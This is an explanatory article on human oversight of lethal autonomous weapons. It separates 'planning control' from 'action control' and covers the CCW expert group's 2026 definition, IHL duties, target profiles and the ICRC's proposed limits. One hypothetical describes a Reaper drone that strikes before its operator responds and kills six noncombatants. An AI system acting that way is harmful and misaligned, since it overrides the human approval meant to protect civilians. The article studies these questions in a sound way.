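# Planning control and action control: two requirements for human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons

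## Autonomous weapons and the law on attacks

A lethal autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets on its own. An engagement is one use of force against one target, and activation is the moment after which the weapon can attack without a further human decision. The weapon finds targets by comparing what its sensors detect with characteristics people specified in advance. The person who activates it may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish broadcaster A News explained after the latest UN conference on the subject.

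Autonomous weapons have existed for decades. The US Navy put one, a radar-guided gun, into service in 1980, and armed forces have so far used them mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. The international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects that to change because machine learning lets weapons recognise more kinds of target in less predictable surroundings. Armed forces also have reason to want these weapons because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), they could operate where communications are poor or absent and a weapon that waits for an operator's order may be useless. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), pointed to growing reports that forces already use them in battle, although public information does not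 always show how involved a human was in a particular attack.

People can control an autonomous weapon both before and after they activate it. Planning control consists of the limits they set before activation on the weapon's targets and on the situations, duration, area and scale of its use. Action control is their ability to supervise the weapon while it operates, intervene in time and deactivate it.

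### One attack from planning to assessment

In NATO practice, which Sari sets out in detail, selecting a target involves a long series of decisions. For a target that planners know about in advance, the alliance's political council first decides which sets of targets planners may consider. Analysts locate and describe candidates within those sets. Others check the intelligence behind each candidate, and reviewers assess whether it is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would respect the rules of engagement. Planners rank the targets that pass, weigh the expected harm to civilians, and send a prioritised list to the units that will carry out the attacks. Just before firing, a unit must obtain positive identification, which means confirming that the object in front of it is the one on the list. Afterwards, staff assess the result. Targets identified too late for this process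 go through a compressed version of it, often with less detail about each.

An autonomous weapon carries out the last steps in this series, while people still carry out the first. Before activation, they choose a category of target, such as enemy air-defence radars, and decide that its members are lawful to attack. They build a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon will treat as marking a target, and set how closely an object must match it. The British campaign group Article 36 pointed out in *Target profiles* (2020) that every weapon that finds and strikes targets by itself needs such a profile. Once someone activates the weapon, it searches, matches an object to the profile and attacks. Comparing sensor data with a profile replaces the unit's positive identification, and the weapon also determines which individual object to hit, when and where.

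The Phalanx, one of the two standard examples in this field, is a gun that defends a ship at close range. The US Navy introduced it in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Once the crew have switched it to automatic operation, the gun searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires, and checks whether it destroyed the target, all without operator input during the engagement. It has this mode because an incoming missile may leave a sailor no time to respond. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a human-supervised autonomous mode.

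The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a flying warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter article for the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, describes how it carries out an attack. Its operators can launch it into a designated area with no intelligence about where any target is. It searches there for radar emissions, and when it detects one, it compares the signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems. If the match is confirmed, it dives at the source, but it aborts if the radar stops emitting. People decide beforehand that active hostile radars are military objectives, assemble the library and set the confidence that a match requires. The Harpy's onboard system does everything that concerns the individual radar. The munition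 destroys itself in the strike, so somebody has to find out by other means what it hit.

The Phalanx and the Harpy share a label but can differ in how much their operators know about the targets. A Phalanx crew is on the ship with the gun and knows roughly what it will shoot at, which is anything closing fast on the ship. The Harpy's operators may know only the type of target and the area.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

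A remotely piloted drone does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon if a person selects the target and gives the order to fire, however far away that person is. The definition also does not depend on artificial intelligence, since some autonomous weapons use none and much military AI is not used in weapons.

Software that only recommends targets is harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons. Sari describes Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly cross-references telecommunications, images and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged telephone is at a particular address, before it generates an alert for a human analyst. Tools like this apply no force, and a human makes at least one decision between their output and an attack. This difference matters legally because autonomous weapons are subject to the rules on weapons. In practice, the difference can be much smaller.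 Sari accepts that some of these tools leave the operator with little to do except confirm, and an operator who confirms every recommendation makes the decision only formally.

Writers on the subject often sort weapons by the place of the human in the "loop" of finding and attacking a target:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person acts. The remotely piloted drone is the usual case.
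- With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a Phalanx crew can.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the weapon is running. A Harpy after launch is an example.

The labels are useful but incomplete, because they describe only what people do while the weapon operates. People choose a Harpy's library, match threshold and search area, but the label "out of the loop" doesn't cover those decisions.

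States have spent more than a decade trying to agree on their own definition of autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively cruel effects and whose members decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done most of the drafting.

Much of the argument there has been about which verbs should describe these weapons. The US Department of Defense's directive covers weapons that "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. In November 2024 the GGE provisionally agreed on systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target, a wording that the Congressional Research Service (2025) considers similar to the American one. The Group dropped "identify" in May 2025. By December, "identify" was back in the GGE on LAWS's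 *Rolling text* (2025), the running draft from which the states worked, with "and" joining all three verbs.

If a weapon must perform every listed function alone before it counts as autonomous, a government could claim that its weapon falls outside the definition because a human makes some small contribution to one of them. "Select" is also ambiguous. It can include both the operator's choice of a category, such as enemy vehicles, and the machine's discovery of a particular vehicle, in which case selection is partly human in every autonomous weapon. If it means only the machine's discovery, selection looks fully automatic because the definition omits the human part. Sari concludes that the verbs cannot settle the matter and that one should ask which selection tasks people perform before activation and which they delegate. He wanted the Group to return to "select and engage", with "select"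 understood to include identification.

The Group kept all three verbs in its final report. Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weaponry and technology whose parts together "can identify, select, and engage a target with force" without a human operator intervening. The Group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Delegates had stopped the clock that evening, and the talks ended in the early hours of the 5th. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The text is non-binding, as Reuters noted in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

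The key word in the characterisation is "can". According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said before the adoption that the Group understood the paragraph to concern what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its primary function or the purpose for which it was designed. The Group had considered proposals to include those criteria but did not adopt them. A weapon that its owner describes as an aid to human gunners would therefore seem to fall within the characterisation if it can find and attack targets on its own, even if the crew seldom lets it do so.

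Delegations also disagreed about the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that many thought it unnecessary because humanitarian law does not classify weapons by lethality and an autonomous weapon can also injure people or destroy objects. South Korea wanted "lethal force" in the opening sentence, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), but the report uses only "force". It keeps "lethal" in the name of the weapon and deals with effects in a subparagraph. New Zealand's delegate said the compromise meant that a particular use need not kill anyone.

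Most of the remaining difficulty lies in subparagraph (a), which covers how a human choice of targets affects whether a weapon counts as autonomous. The weapon is still autonomous if people define only a category or class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. It is not autonomous if the personnel who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as, in the chair's example, a particular formation they had identified. On this reading, "enemy tanks in this valley" would be a class, while the tank company that a reconnaissance aircraft has just found and reported would be a specific group.

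CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an older American design for a missile that would carry six anti-armour submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a concentration of vehicles selected by a human. Each submunition would then pick and attack a vehicle without human intervention. The exception appears to put this weapon outside paragraph 25 because people chose the group, even though a machine chooses the individual target.

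Several states saw a loophole here. Ireland's delegate argued that an operator's assessment of a group becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels, so the weapon may encounter different targets from the ones a human identified. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would have required a human to determine each target within the group. The chair's recorded understanding addresses part of this concern by ruling out presenting a general category as a group, but it does not limit how much time may pass between people identifying a formation and the weapon reaching it. The paragraph also remains provisional. Türkiye stressed that, by its own terms, it is descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

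### What the law requires people to anticipate

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places its duties on people, and those duties still apply when a machine selects the targets. Two of the three rules that matter most for attacks are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

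The rule on precautions, set out mainly in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires constant practical effort to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods with the aim of limiting civilian harm and, where several targets would bring a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Some states, including Türkiye, have not joined the treaty, but lawyers widely regard the duty to verify as binding on all states under customary law.

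The rules on proportionality, distinction and verification all concern what people can foresee. Proportionality requires weighing expected harm against anticipated advantage, so an attack is judged by what the attacker could reasonably expect rather than by its outcome. Distinction also depends on foresight, because nobody can direct an attack at a military objective without some sound expectation of what the weapon will hit. Verification can protect people only if it happens before the attack.

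The Harpy's operators know at launch that it will dive on a hostile radar if it finds one, but they may not know whether that radar stands in an empty field or next to a block of flats. The signal is the same in both places, and a library of radar signatures contains no information about a radar's surroundings. The expected civilian harm might be nil in the field and unacceptable beside the flats, so the operators cannot properly judge proportionality until they know which radar the weapon will strike. The same problem arises in choosing between targets that would put civilians at more or less risk. Distinction also becomes less certain with a weapon that recognises targets by their appearance. In one mode, the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon, matches what its camera sees against learned features of a target type, and those features are only a proxy for the facts that make an object lawful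 to attack.

Sari's article for the Lieber Institute divides verification into four tasks. An attacker must gather information about the target, assess that information's reliability, determine the object's legal status, and confirm that it is the object the force will strike. People can complete all four before launch if a person has chosen the target, but if the machine chooses it, they can complete only the legal classification, and only for a category of objects. In Sari's example, deciding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher rather than an ice-cream van.

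The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of this body of law, draws a stricter conclusion from the same facts. It holds that people cannot delegate the legal judgements to a machine. Because the weapon acts alone once activated, users must satisfy themselves beforehand that every strike it might carry out will be lawful, across the whole area and period of its operation. The ICRC proposes tight limits on target types, duration, area and situations of use because nobody could honestly make that judgement without them.

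Sari objects that this is impossible. Before activation there is no particular object to verify, so a rule that reserved every legal determination to humans at that point would outlaw all autonomous weapons, which the ICRC itself does not advocate. He seems right that no one can confirm the identity of an object the weapon has not yet found, but judgement in advance can still be useful. When a weapon is used against incoming missiles over open sea, the possible strikes are so similar that a single assessment may cover nearly all of them, though it could not do so for a weapon operating over a town for a day.

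Sari sees three options for the judgements that still have to be made after the weapon is activated. The weapon can send its sensor data to a human and leave the decision to them, which slows the attack and removes much of the reason for using an autonomous weapon. It can make the assessment itself, but current systems are widely thought to be incapable of weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Or designers can program it to break off whenever an attack would raise a question it cannot handle. This is technically the easiest option, but it would rule out many lawful attacks, because the weapon would have to abandon any target whose destruction might damage even a single civilian building nearby.

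## How planning control and action control are told apart

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wanted two kinds ruled out altogether: weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that people design or use to apply force against human beings. For the rest it proposed a combination of four measures:

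- Limits on the types of target, such as allowing only military objectives by nature. These are objects that are military in themselves, like a tank, whatever anyone is doing with them at the time.
- Limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, partly so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack.
- Limits on the situations of use, such as allowing the weapon only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
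- Requirements for human–machine interaction, notably to ensure effective supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation.

People settle the first three measures before they activate the weapon, so these belong to planning control. The fourth belongs to action control because it concerns what people can do while the weapon is running. The ICRC put all four in one list without making this distinction, and it did not say whether a state could make up for a loose limit on area, for example, with closer supervision.

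When the ICRC (2026) restated its position in March, it kept the four measures but made some of the wording stricter. Situations without civilians, which it had given in 2021 as an example of a possible limit ("such as"), became the limit itself ("namely"). The ICRC also dropped the phrase "human–machine interaction" and asked directly for effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation.

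"Planning control" and "action control" are descriptive names for these two groups of measures. Official texts on military AI use other terms. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) reports that the GGE's principles refer to "human-machine interaction", the Call to Action from the REAIM summits on military AI to "human oversight", and a US political declaration to oversight by senior officials. None of these phrases indicates whether the human acts before or after the weapon starts.

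A closer parallel is the "advance control directive" that the philosopher Devitt proposed in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would authorise a system's actions ahead of time, because some systems act too fast for a person to follow and others so slowly that attention lapses. They would prepare by watching simulations of the system, slowed down or sped up to a human pace. The directive resembles planning control, but Devitt also intends it to establish who is responsible for what the system does, which a limit on area or time does not do by itself.

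### The three groups in the SIPRI and ICRC report

A year before the ICRC published its list, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) sorted much the same measures into three groups in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They wrote it for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), after a workshop where experts worked through fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

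Controls on the weapon's parameters of use cover the type of target, the area and time of operation, the weapon's effects and its fail-safe mechanisms. To control the environment where the weapon will operate, an armed force can choose an area without civilians, or keep civilians out with an exclusion zone at sea or with barriers and warning signs on land. Forces already use such measures with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air defences. Controls through human–machine interaction let users supervise the weapon, veto or override its actions, abort its task or deactivate it.

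These groups overlap. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that limits on time and area appear in both of the first two. Deactivation is also listed both among the weapon's parameters, as a function that triggers automatically, and under human–machine interaction, as something an operator does. The groups overlap because the report sorts measures primarily by what people control (the weapon, its surroundings, or their own link to it) and only secondarily by when they control it.

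The separate group for the environment is still useful, because it includes measures that the two-part division handles badly. People can make an attack safer without touching the weapon. Suppose a navy declares an exclusion zone before it activates a weapon there. Declaring the zone is planning control. But patrol boats then have to turn merchant ships away for as long as the weapon operates. This isn't planning control, because the crews respond to events as they happen, and it isn't action control, because they neither supervise the weapon nor stop it.

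Boulanin and colleagues also followed each group of controls through design, deployment and use. Designers have to build a mechanism for supervision, and armed forces have to train the people who will use it. Planners then decide how supervision will work on a particular mission. People supervise the weapon only after activation. Much of the work behind action control therefore happens before activation. Because people nearly always prepare for control in advance, a test based on time must use the point at which they exercise it.

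### Two criteria and three hard cases

One criterion for telling the two kinds apart is when people exercise control, before activation or after it. Another is what their decision acts on, which can be the conditions of use, such as the permitted targets and area, or the running system. Usually the criteria agree. A commander who restricts a weapon to enemy radars decides before activation and sets a condition of use. An operator who aborts an attack decides after activation and acts on the running system. For some measures, however, they give conflicting or mixed answers:

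| Measure | When people decide | What the decision acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruct timer set before launch | Before activation | The running system, which the timer ends |
| Geographic boundary changed in flight | After activation | The conditions of use |
| Fresh authorisation after a set number of engagements | The cap before activation, the authorisation later | The conditions of use (the cap) and the running system (the authorisation) |

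Timing is the better guide where the two conflict, because it determines what people can know when they decide. Boulanin and colleagues give the examples of a house that stops being a military objective once enemy troops no longer use it, and of civilians who move close to a target. People who decide before activation can only estimate the chance of such changes, while those who decide afterwards may be able to see them.

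Suppose that operators set a munition to destroy itself after thirty minutes. The timer ends the flight just as an operator's command would, but it is planning control because its setting reflects only what the operators expected at launch. If a bus parks beside the target after twenty minutes, the timer still has ten minutes to run. A fail-safe that responds to an event, such as a malfunction or the crossing of a boundary, is also planning control. The weapon may stop, destroy itself or return to a set area, but people chose that response in advance and nobody judges at the time whether it is right.

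A time limit that depends on a person sending a command is action control. Among the ways to limit a weapon's time in operation, Boulanin and colleagues include activating it for a limited period and then deactivating it remotely. In a mission plan, this could look like the same thirty-minute limit, but if the enemy jams the radio link after twenty-five minutes, the weapon may keep operating. Reviewers would need to find out which kind of limit the plan contains.

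Changing a boundary in flight raises the opposite difficulty. A limit on area is typically a planning measure, but an operator who shrinks the search area because refugees have entered it is exercising action control, because the operator is intervening in response to something that happened after activation. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, includes such changes among an operator's tasks in *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, an article for Just Security. She writes that operators observe a weapon, terminate its engagements and guide it, partly by authorising updates and adjustments. Once the weapon has received the new boundary, it can keep to it without further attention from the operator, and a later loss of contact need not undo the change.

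The answer also depends on when activation happens. Some munitions might need an arming command from a human when they reach the target area. Activation would then come only with that command, so changing a boundary during the flight would still be planning control.

Fresh authorisation is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose a weapon may attack three vehicles and must then wait for approval. The cap of three is planning control. The approval is also planning control, because the weapon cannot attack again until a human decides, which makes the approval a new activation. It looks like action control because it comes in the middle of a mission, but whoever gives it is planning the next three engagements, with better information because they can consider what the first three attacks did.

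An approval requirement therefore does not let anyone stop the second engagement if it starts to go wrong. To do that, operators would still need to supervise the weapon and have a working stop command. An approval requirement does have an advantage over a veto if the link fails, because a weapon awaiting approval stays idle, while a weapon subject only to a veto may go on attacking.

How many engagements one approval may cover is partly a legal question. Roff and Moyes (2016) argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that a weapon must not move from one attack to another unless a human orders it to, and that humans must make a legal judgement about each attack. But they accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and that the law does not settle how far apart these may be in space or time.

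Lawyers also disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because the weapon then endangers any person or object in its area of operation that fits its target profile. Others say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. The three vehicles might all belong to one attack on the first view, but there could be three attacks on the second, and Roff and Moyes's rule would then require three orders.

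### What other divisions bring out

Roff and Moyes divide human control into three layers. The first covers design, development, acquisition and training before hostilities. The second is control during attacks, when a commander weighs what she expects the weapon to do in a specific place and time against the risk of unwanted outcomes. The third is accountability afterwards. Planning control and action control both fall mainly within the second layer, so "before" in this scheme means before hostilities, not before the weapon is activated.

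Roff and Moyes also consider rank, which the two-part division leaves out. A limit on area is planning control whether a captain sets it for one afternoon's attack or a headquarters sets it for an entire front. Roff and Moyes would not accept the headquarters' limit as sufficient, because they place the necessary legal judgement at the tactical level, where people know about the particular attack, and hold that orders from higher up cannot replace it. They are more permissive about intervention. They would allow another system or process to intervene in place of a human, and their idea of "timely" ranges from picoseconds to days. Action control requires a person, so an automatic cut-out that met their standard would count here as planning control.

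A framework built around Dutch military practice also distinguishes the periods before, during and after a weapon's deployment. In each period, it considers three layers: the technology, the people who work with it and the institutions that govern them. Before deployment, Dutch forces have a mission mandate from the UN or NATO, rules of engagement and a setting for how tightly to control each weapon. During deployment, a forward air controller may direct the release of a weapon. Afterwards, staff assess the damage, and units report each use through the military police to the public prosecution office.

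With a fully autonomous weapon, two squares of this grid are empty, both in the middle period. Nobody controls the specific actions the weapon takes to pursue its goal, and no independent institution monitors it while it operates. Action control would fill only the first gap. Neither planning control nor action control includes the period after deployment, but that period also matters because reports on one attack can lead a force to change its rules of engagement before the next.

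Life-cycle accounts start much earlier, with the people who design the weapon. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Trabucco imagines a Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left and kills six noncombatants. Public discussion then centres on the operator. Trabucco would also examine the developers and the campaign planner who introduced the drone into that environment and authorised it to strike in remote areas. The failure appears while the operator is supervising the drone, but somebody had decided earlier that it could fire without the operator's answer.

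In the Just Security article, Trabucco divides the work between developers, commanders and operators. She thinks that a commander's limits on area, targets and time can have more effect than a last-minute intervention, and that operators have, in some ways, the least control. This division helps to show who has to do what, but counting everyone's contribution risks mistaking many small contributions for sufficient control. Trabucco does not claim that the stages add up to sufficient control. Boulanin and colleagues hold that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use. They count the people who plan an attack among the weapon's users, so their warning seems to apply more to reliance on design and general policy than to the limits planners set for a particular attack.

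Some writers give design far more weight. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, points out that people write the software that controls these weapons and define the decision processes in it. If that were enough for human control, every autonomous weapon would be under human control as soon as its programmers had finished, and there would be little left to require of commanders or operators. Article 36, by contrast, argues that the law requires humans to judge an attack on a specific objective in the circumstances at the time, and that programming this judgement into a machine amounts to giving it up.

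Article 36 has the stronger argument, because a programmer cannot know years ahead whether a radar will stand next to a block of flats. Software can still enforce planning control. A target library that contains only military radars limits what the weapon may attack, even if the manufacturer installed it. But code that picks one vehicle out of a group does not become such a limit just because a person wrote it.

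A list of measures may also fail to show whether the people in control understand the weapon. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides control into awareness, weaponeering (fitting the weapon to the task), context control, predictability and accountability, and it treats knowledge of the weapon as the foundation. Planning control exists only on paper if a commander sets an area, a time limit and a target type for a weapon she doesn't understand. The same is true of action control if an operator watches a screen without knowing why the weapon has turned towards a building.

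The amount of control varies as well. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for limits on these weapons, ranks levels of human supervision in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. At the highest level, a commander or operator is fully aware of the target area at the time of the specific attack and can react to any changes since the attack was planned. Boulanin and colleagues use a similar scale for the choice of target, which runs from users who deliberate before every use of force to a weapon that attacks unless its users veto it. In between, users choose from a list or approve a target. If those users approve whatever the weapon proposes, Boulanin and colleagues think it may be an autonomous weapon in disguise.

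## Planning control: choosing permitted targets and situations

A commander who plans to use an autonomous weapon has to decide what it may attack and in which situations it may operate. The two decisions depend on each other. A target profile that fits enemy lorries may be fairly safe on a road that only an army uses and very dangerous on a road full of refugees.

### How a target profile stands in for a legal category

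Under IHL, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals, not military contribution or advantage, so a target profile can only set conditions on those measurements. The campaigner Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, pointed out that operators also depend on the profile to understand what their weapon can do.

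Planners who describe enemy radars by the signals they emit are therefore translating a legal category, military objectives, into measurements. The translation is sound if everything in the area that matches the description is a military objective when the weapon strikes. It fails if a civilian object matches, or if a matching object was a military objective when the planners checked but has since stopped being one.

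A better sensor can help with an accidental match but not with a change of status. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus has the same shape, heat and speed on both journeys, so a weapon could recognise it correctly and still attack civilians.

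The difficulty is greater with people. A machine detects a pattern that people have told it to treat as a person. Article 36's podcast episode *Target profiles and labels* describes profiles as a simplification of reality and notes that a machine does not recognise a person as a person. But the law protects some people who exactly fit the pattern of a soldier, including anyone who is surrendering or is out of action because of wounds or sickness.

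The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the position paper behind its current proposals, explains why these protections are hard to turn into measurements. There is no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor data as one lifting a weapon to fire. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical care, which could look like an advance.

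Whether a person is a lawful target can also depend on their intent, which a camera may be unable to detect. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants to sell them for personal gain, but if he is taking them to help the other side, he is a lawful target for as long as he takes part.

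When software derives a profile from examples through machine learning, nobody may know which features it relies on, whereas a commander can at least read the conditions in a profile that engineers wrote by hand. A commander who doesn't know what the profile contains cannot tell whether it is a good substitute for the legal category. In an outline for regulation, Moyes (2019) proposed prohibiting systems whose profiles come from machine learning in such a way that commanders do not know the actual characteristics that will trigger force.

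### The case for military objectives by nature

The ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Its main argument is that users have to judge the legal status of targets before activation, so they should permit only targets whose status will probably stay the same until the strike. For example, a warship that is a military objective today will very likely still be one tomorrow.

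Other objects qualify only for a time. The ICRC mentions a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The bridge qualifies because of what the enemy intends to do with it, and the signs of such intentions are small, varied and do not fit a general profile. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not a military objective. A profile includes this presumption only if somebody finds a way to build it in.

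The ICRC also argues that objects made for war tend to look different from civilian ones. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a particular military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship by mistake. But a weapon that targets the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over may well attack similar trucks in which civilians are fleeing.

The restriction lowers these risks without removing them. A tank that its crew abandoned a month ago may no longer offer any military advantage, and a crew climbing out to surrender has the same protection as infantry with their hands up. The restriction also puts an armed force at a military disadvantage if its enemy travels in pickup trucks. The trucks are lawful targets while soldiers are using them, but the force could not use autonomous weapons against them and would need a person to select each one.

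In December 2025, the running draft of the GGE on LAWS included a measure that would restrict the use of these weapons to "military objects", which is not the legal term. The phrase could mean only objects that are military in themselves, or it could mean any military objective, in which case the measure would add nothing to existing law. The ICRC treated the measure as an earlier version of its own restriction and objected when the draft report of July 2026 left it out. It asked states to insert a line confining the use of these weapons to military objectives by nature, and repeated the request in person in September.

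### The proposed ban on targeting people

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people rather than restrict them. The prohibition would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any weapon whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. This is a judgement about likely use, and it leaves open the possibility of a lawful use.

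The most obvious candidate for a permitted situation is a stretch of front line that every civilian has left. Clearing out civilians removes the need to tell them from soldiers, but it doesn't protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, most of whom will be at the front line. The ICRC also warns that forces might use these weapons in swarms or otherwise at scale, repeatedly striking soldiers who are already out of action. Depending on the circumstances, that could violate the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Limiting the situations in which these weapons are used therefore cannot replace a ban on targeting people.

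The words "presence, proximity or contact" come from the treaty on anti-personnel mines, which the ICRC regards as a precedent because a mine is a very simple autonomous weapon. States first restricted landmines in 1980 and 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine could stay live. Most states then decided that these rules were not enough for mines set off by a person, and banned those mines in 1997, but left anti-vehicle mines lawful. The comparison with drones is imperfect, because a mine reacts to little more than pressure or movement and can lie in the ground for years, whereas a drone may carry a camera and fly for an hour. But even a drone with a better camera would have to distinguish surrender from attack, and there is no agreed description of that difference, let alone a target profile based on one.

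The ICRC expects that such weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals, and to police forces, which are allowed to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, argues that developers can reduce bias in these systems but cannot eliminate it, and that a ban would remove the possibility of biased automated killing.

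Supporters of a ban disagree more about its place and urgency than about its content. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argued for the prohibition but stressed that it would not address many other concerns about autonomous weapons. For instance, a ban on profiles of people would not protect passengers when the weapon targets their vehicle. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch told the Group on 1 September 2026 that the prohibitions should extend to weapons that target people. It was prepared to leave the change to later treaty negotiations because it feared losing the text that states already had.

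### The states that resist fixed limits

Existing IHL does not explicitly include either limit, and the ICRC calls both additional and complementary to it. Several governments object to fixed additions of this kind. In Geneva, after the ICRC had asked for the "by nature" clause, they discussed the list of measures as a whole and did not directly address that clause or the proposed ban, but their reasons would apply to both.

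According to the United Nations transcript, Israel said that current IHL is sufficient to regulate any weapon with autonomous capabilities. It wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome and saw the listed measures as practical tools that a force may use in some circumstances. Australia said it could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The United Arab Emirates found limits on target types useful but did not want a fixed set of criteria. China found the references to duration and geographical scope too limiting and suggested keeping only the reference to types of targets. It insisted that the test of lawful use is whether a force has respected principles such as distinction.

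The United States offered the most developed alternative. It told the Group that the rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's expected effects and measures that limit civilian harm. Its proposed wording would have people direct the weapon's effects against military objectives, for example by "adjusting the types of targets" it can engage. Under that wording, a commander could permit attacks on requisitioned lorries if the assessment supported it. Six years earlier, in its statement *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States had argued to the same body that these technologies can help forces comply with the law and that taking such opportunities can be as important as minimising risks. A categorical ban would give up any such benefit.

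A safeguard's absence from existing law is a weak objection on its own, since states were meeting to consider what an instrument might contain. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that Pakistan made this point in March, when some delegations raised that objection to the concept of human control. Pakistan thought the Group should ask whether its safeguards could meet present-day challenges. In response to the demand for flexibility, the ICRC noted that the measures set no thresholds and reflect how armed forces already use such weapons.

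The complaint that a fixed limit would rule out lawful attacks is stronger. If a reconnaissance team has watched a column of requisitioned lorries full of ammunition cross an empty desert, a commander can be confident about the lorries' status, but a strict "by nature" rule still seems to forbid the attack. The rule may exclude fewer lawful attacks than this example suggests, because under paragraph 25 of the Group's report a weapon sent against a specific group that people have already identified may not count as autonomous. The rule would mainly affect open-ended permissions, such as an order to attack any lorry of a certain type on the desert road that afternoon. The commander then has to vouch for lorries that nobody has seen yet, and the ICRC's worry about changing status is most serious in such cases.

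### Situations without civilians

Limiting targets does not protect people who live beside an enemy radar, so the ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. According to its position paper, armed forces are loosening the constraints that have confined most existing autonomous weapons to such situations.

The condition is much easier to write into an order than to confirm in practice. Planners have to check the whole area the weapon may search, for the whole time it will operate, to find out who is there and which objects could trigger it. The ICRC argues that an attack would be indiscriminate if the user activated the weapon without knowing what besides the intended target might trigger it, or sent it after troop carriers where the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

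Commanders must draw on all the sources reasonably available to them, which might include aerial images, patrols and reports from people who know the local traffic. An evacuation order is not enough by itself to show that an area is free of civilians, since some residents cannot or will not leave, and they remain civilians. A fence or guarded checkpoint gives better assurance than a single observation because it also limits who can enter later, as long as someone keeps watching it.

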